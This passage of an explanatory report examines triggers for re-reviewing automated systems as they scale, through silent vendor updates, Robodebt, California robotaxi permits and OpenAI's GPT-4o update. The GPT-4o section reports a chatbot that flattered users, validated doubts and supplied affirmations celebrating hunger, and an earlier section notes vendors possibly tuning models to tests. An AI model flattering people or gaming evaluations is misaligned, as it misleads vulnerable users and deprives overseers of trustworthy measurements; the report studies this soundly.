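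Finally, the vendor may change the model without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their models:

- Five document a way for customers to stay on a fixed version.
- Two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.
- None lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it tested.

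The model name deepseek-chat referred to a succession of different models over 19 months. One rater assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only what companies make public.

An office can keep the same version of the tool where the vendor allows it and sign a contract that requires notice of changes. It can also run the same 500 stored claims through the tool every week. If 15 of them go to a different queue than before and nobody at the office has changed anything, the vendor has probably changed the tool, unless its answers normally vary that much. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats every new version as a new candidate that has to pass its own tests and limited trial. Under that approach, the benefits office would go back to a smaller volume after a major update, because its record of clean cases comes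 from the old model.

Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers of their own. A large change in what a model can do, or in what it refuses to do, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documents, and a change to a component around the model, such as a filter or the standing instructions, would require a logged disclosure. They warn that companies may tune their models to the tests and let them drift in areas the tests don't cover. The benefits office should therefore regularly replace some of its stored claims and keep them from the vendor.

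### The objection that triggers slow useful systems

Delay can do more harm than it prevents. The triage tool reaches full use 35 months later if its use doubles at each step than if it grows tenfold. If officers without the tool misplace ten more urgent claims a month than they would with it, the slower plan could leave up to 350 people without income for some weeks, far more than the 30 failures risked in a tenfold step.

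Research on staged releases of online products supports part of this objection. In these methods, developers set a harm budget, which limits how much harm a release may cause, and then expand the release as fast as the budget allows. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) gives the example of a budget that allows lost trips from no more than 1,000 users. In a simulation in *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), a new feature harmed users at first and helped them later. A budget that was too small could keep the feature from ever reaching half of users. Saving more of the budget for the later stages made the release grow faster overall.

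However, a formal limit need not be slower than good judgement. *Balancing Risk and Reward* also compared its method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had chosen the steps without an explicit budget. Their schedule was roughly the same as one the method produced. But online companies can often see a lost trip or click within days, whereas the benefits office may have to wait months for an appeal.

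The best way to speed up growth is therefore to find failures sooner. The bound of 3k assumes that nobody intervenes before the stage ends. If one claim in 1,000 fails, the first failure would occur after about 1,000 claims on average. If the office phoned a sample of people in the slow queue every week, it might discover the problem after two or three failures and stop. A tenfold step would then be much less dangerous, and the four-month wait could be shorter.

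Reviews can also start before the tool reaches a limit. If the office begins a two-week review when volume reaches 80% of the limit, growth may not have to pause.

The argument from delay also depends on knowing that the old process is worse. The office should count the urgent claims that officers misplace when sorting by hand, using the same definition and waiting period as for the tool. If officers misplace urgent claims more often than the tool does, the review can approve a larger step and record the comparison as the reason.

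## Three systems that were scaled up: welfare debts, robotaxis and a chatbot

The benefits office in those examples is invented, but three real systems have public records detailed enough to trace what reviewers examined, what grew afterwards and which trigger was missing. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme. California publishes its decisions on robotaxis, and OpenAI wrote a frank account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. Most of these records exist because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often growth causes harm.

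### Robodebt

Robodebt was a government programme that used fixed rules, not machine learning, to find people who had received too much welfare money. It matters here because the government removed a human check while greatly increasing the number of cases, which can happen with any automated system. Europe's AI Act would probably not cover such a scheme, but Canada's directive would.

Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because each payment depended on it, but the tax data gave yearly totals. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the two differed, it automatically raised a debt.

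Suppose a shop assistant earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$20,800, so the average is:

A$20,800 ÷ 26 = A$800 a fortnight

The system would treat her as having earned A$800 in every fortnight she received the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight and demand A$4,550, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and many people on benefits move in and out of work.

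The programme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for payslips. In the automated version of 2016, people received a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they did not, the system could use the average, and they might need payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt. By Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, which was about fifty times the old rate.

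Comparing 30 averaged debts with payslips before this expansion could have exposed the problem. Even if only one averaged debt in ten had been wrong, this check would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

Officials also had legal warnings. Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the pilot, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals later rejected averaged debts in many cases, but the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice also found the method unlawful, and the department never had the draft finalised. The government conceded this in a Federal Court case in November 2019.

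By then, 526,000 people had received debt notices, according to Information Age. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. People took out loans or used their pension savings to pay, and the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

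In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). In June 2026 a court approved a second settlement, in which the government had agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people will receive tax-free compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to protect the payments. This was almost seven years after the government stopped using averaging.

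Triggers based on volume, loss of human checking and adverse tribunal rulings would each have required a new review. It is much less certain that a review would have stopped the scheme. Officials had received legal advice, and the notices kept going out during several inquiries by oversight bodies. The government had also counted the expected recoveries in its budget, which gave it a financial incentive similar to the one in the Dutch benefits scandal. The scheme needed a reviewer who had the power to stop the notices and did not depend on the savings.

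Whether the method was lawful also did not depend on volume, since even a single averaged debt could be invalid. A volume trigger would have limited the number of people harmed, but a proper legal review before the pilot could have protected all of them.

### Robotaxis in California

California requires robotaxi companies to get permission before many kinds of expansion. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. Its Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides, and reviews the company's passenger safety plan. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how the two sets of permits work together.

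The DMV's latest rules, approved in April 2026, require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to launch a commercial service. For ordinary cars, each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles are safe.

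The mileage alone is weak evidence about rare accidents. If a particular failure never occurs in 50,000 miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about one per 17,000 miles, a distance many motorists drive in little more than a year. Most of the evidence about serious crashes therefore has to come from the safety case.

Once a company has a deployment permit, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a new approval before it can:

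- operate in a new area or on a different type of road
- change the approved days or hours
- add another make or model of vehicle
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one
- remove a restriction, for example on driving in bad weather
- change the level of automation

For most vehicles, these changes require another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Increasing the fleet size is not one of these changes, so a company could go from 50 cars to 1,000 on the same streets without needing this approval. The DMV may still order it to reduce its fleet after a problem.

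San Francisco had raised this issue in 2023, when its transport agency, SFMTA, requested a new hearing. The agency objected that the commission had let Waymo start a commercial service with no limits on area, hours or fleet size. It also wanted Waymo to report incidents in which its cars obstructed the street.

#### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received its first approval for a paid driverless service in June 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. That service ran at night in part of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

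A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. While it investigated, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never resumed its driverless service in the city, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

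The August collision had worked as a trigger, since it led to a smaller fleet within days. But the remaining cars would still respond dangerously to a person trapped underneath.

#### Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has expanded in stages:

| DMV approval | Commission approval | What Waymo could add |
|---|---|---|
| Before the commission's decision | 10 August 2023 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
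| 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | San José and more of the Peninsula |
| 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai |

The most recent approval should allow Waymo to offer rides in 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, though the company says it will expand gradually.

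A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, between the last two approvals, caused a problem that a test with a few cars would probably not have produced. Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and cars stopped in the street. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move by hand during the peak of the outage.

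San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut when it protested the 2026 expansion, warning that stopped cars could block buses and trams. The commission's staff ruled the protest out of scope because road safety is the DMV's responsibility and the other objections concerned general policy. But the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power cut. The new evidence had some influence, since the staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions. However, their review covered the passenger safety plan, not the cars' ability to drive.

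California has since added a penalty for companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The penalty gives companies a reason to prevent long blockages, but a fire crew can lose critical time in much less than half an hour.

#### The freeway ban

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and the company paused its freeway rides. It recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed freeway service later that year.

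On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. The DMV banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the order does not apply.

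According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo said the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions. The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. This is strong evidence in favour of the service as a whole, but we can learn little from it about freeway construction zones. If freeways made up 5% of the miles and had twice the crash rate of other roads, the overall crash rate would rise by only 5%. A reviewer deciding whether to reopen the freeways needs figures for freeways alone.

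Granting permission in stages did not catch these problems before they appeared on public roads. Cruise had passed through the required stages before its car dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo's cars entered construction zones again after a recall meant to prevent it. In Waymo's November incidents, however, the DMV acted before any injury was reported. Because road type is a separate item in the permit, the department could also bar Waymo from freeways without ending its service on ordinary streets.

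The record probably understates the benefit of the stages, because faults that companies fixed during testing seldom make the news. Comparing California with states that have looser rules would not settle how much the stages help, because Waymo can use the same software and safety practices everywhere, as its decision to pause freeway rides in every market suggests.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A routine update to GPT-4o, one of its models, then made the chatbot noticeably more likely to flatter users and tell them what they wanted to hear. It could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions.

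OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

- **Offline tests** measured the model's performance on stored questions, including mathematics, coding and chat.
- **Safety tests** focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but also covered answers about subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model to judge how it behaved.
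- **A small user trial** compared the new version with the old one, using ratings and usage patterns.

The offline results generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk internally but had no release test for it. Managers had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' vague doubts, and they released the update.

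The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them.

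OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. During training, the model receives scores for its answers and learns to produce the kind that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial separately, so reviewing them one at a time would have missed the problem.

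A larger trial with the same measures would not have found the fault. People often like flattery, so a million ratings would only have shown more precisely that users preferred the new version. OpenAI needed to test whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong or about to harm themselves.

OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call", but one bad launch does not show that testers' doubts should always stop a release. If testers felt uneasy about nine updates in ten, their unease about this one would be weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI has not published how often testers raised similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. A reasonable rule would be to delay the release long enough to turn the doubt into a specific test, which might take a few days for sycophancy.

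#### When users change the purpose

OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. ChatGPT was still a general assistant, but more of its users were relying on it in decisions about their health, relationships and money. Flattery in feedback on a poem does little harm, but it can be dangerous for someone who wants to stop taking medication.

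This kind of change is easy to miss because nobody at the company has to approve it. A new feature needs a developer and a new market usually needs a contract, but users can start asking for a different kind of help at any time. The provider's description of the product may still be accurate, and if only product changes trigger a review, the new use would not lead to one.

The provider can look for such changes by sorting a random sample of conversations by purpose. Suppose 2% of conversations concern serious personal decisions at the time of a review. A monthly sample of 1,000 would then include about 20 of them on average, or about 40 if the share doubled. A trigger at 35 would catch most such increases and rarely give a false alarm. Because these conversations are private, the provider should have software sort them where possible and limit what staff can read.

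A monthly sample of 1,000 would usually miss a rare but serious use, such as asking whether to stop taking a medicine. The provider therefore also needs targeted searches, user reports and tests designed around the worst plausible use.

#### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and harmful personality changes as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, explain even small updates to users and, in some cases, let volunteers try models earlier.

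Some of this is visible in later releases. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a sycophancy test (lower is better) on which the main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. In later work on users in distress, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. These steps address the missing measurement, but they don't show whether managers would now delay a popular update because testers had doubts, since outsiders rarely learn about releases a company holds back.

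Withdrawing a model had also become harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company soon restored access for paying customers. In April it could reverse a few days' changes quickly, partly because few people had become used to the new version.

### The three cases compared

| | Robodebt | Robotaxis | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had been reviewed | A pilot, with legal doubts unresolved | Areas, roads, hours and vehicles | Skills, misuse and users' ratings |
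| What changed | About fifty times as many cases, and far less human checking | More areas, hours, roads and cars | More requests for personal advice, then a more flattering model |
| Time before the system stopped | About five years after the first legal warning | Cruise: 22 days after the pedestrian crash. Waymo on freeways: almost six months after the May incidents, with a pause in between | Four days from release to the start of withdrawal |
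| Most useful trigger | Volume, loss of checking or an adverse ruling | An incident, or growth in fleet size | A change in what users ask for, or testers' doubts |

The difference in speed partly reflects who had to admit the mistake and the consequences they would face. OpenAI could restore an older model within a day and faced complaints from its own users. The Australian government would have had to give up expected revenue and repay people, many of whom did not know their debts were unlawful.

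No single trigger for a new review would have worked for all three systems. Permits tied to territory, like California's, would have missed ChatGPT's shift towards personal advice, which required no expansion into new areas. A monthly sample of users' purposes would not have flagged Robodebt, because it did the same job throughout. The obvious warning for Robodebt would have been its volume, but the equivalent measure for Waymo, a count of passengers, would not have revealed that its cars misread construction zones.

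The evidence is also uneven. The Royal Commission could demand documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), so its account of who knew what is unusually strong. The California record shows what regulators approved and when they intervened, but the companies supplied much of the driving data. The main source on the GPT-4o update is the company that made the mistake. Its admissions of fault are credible, but it does not estimate how many people received or followed harmful advice.

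Researchers could test review triggers more fairly by choosing systems before anyone knows how they will turn out. They could take every pilot in a public register, record its reviewed limits and follow it for several years. They could then compare the pilots that had triggers with those that did not, counting both the useful expansions that reviews delayed and the harms that reviews prevented.
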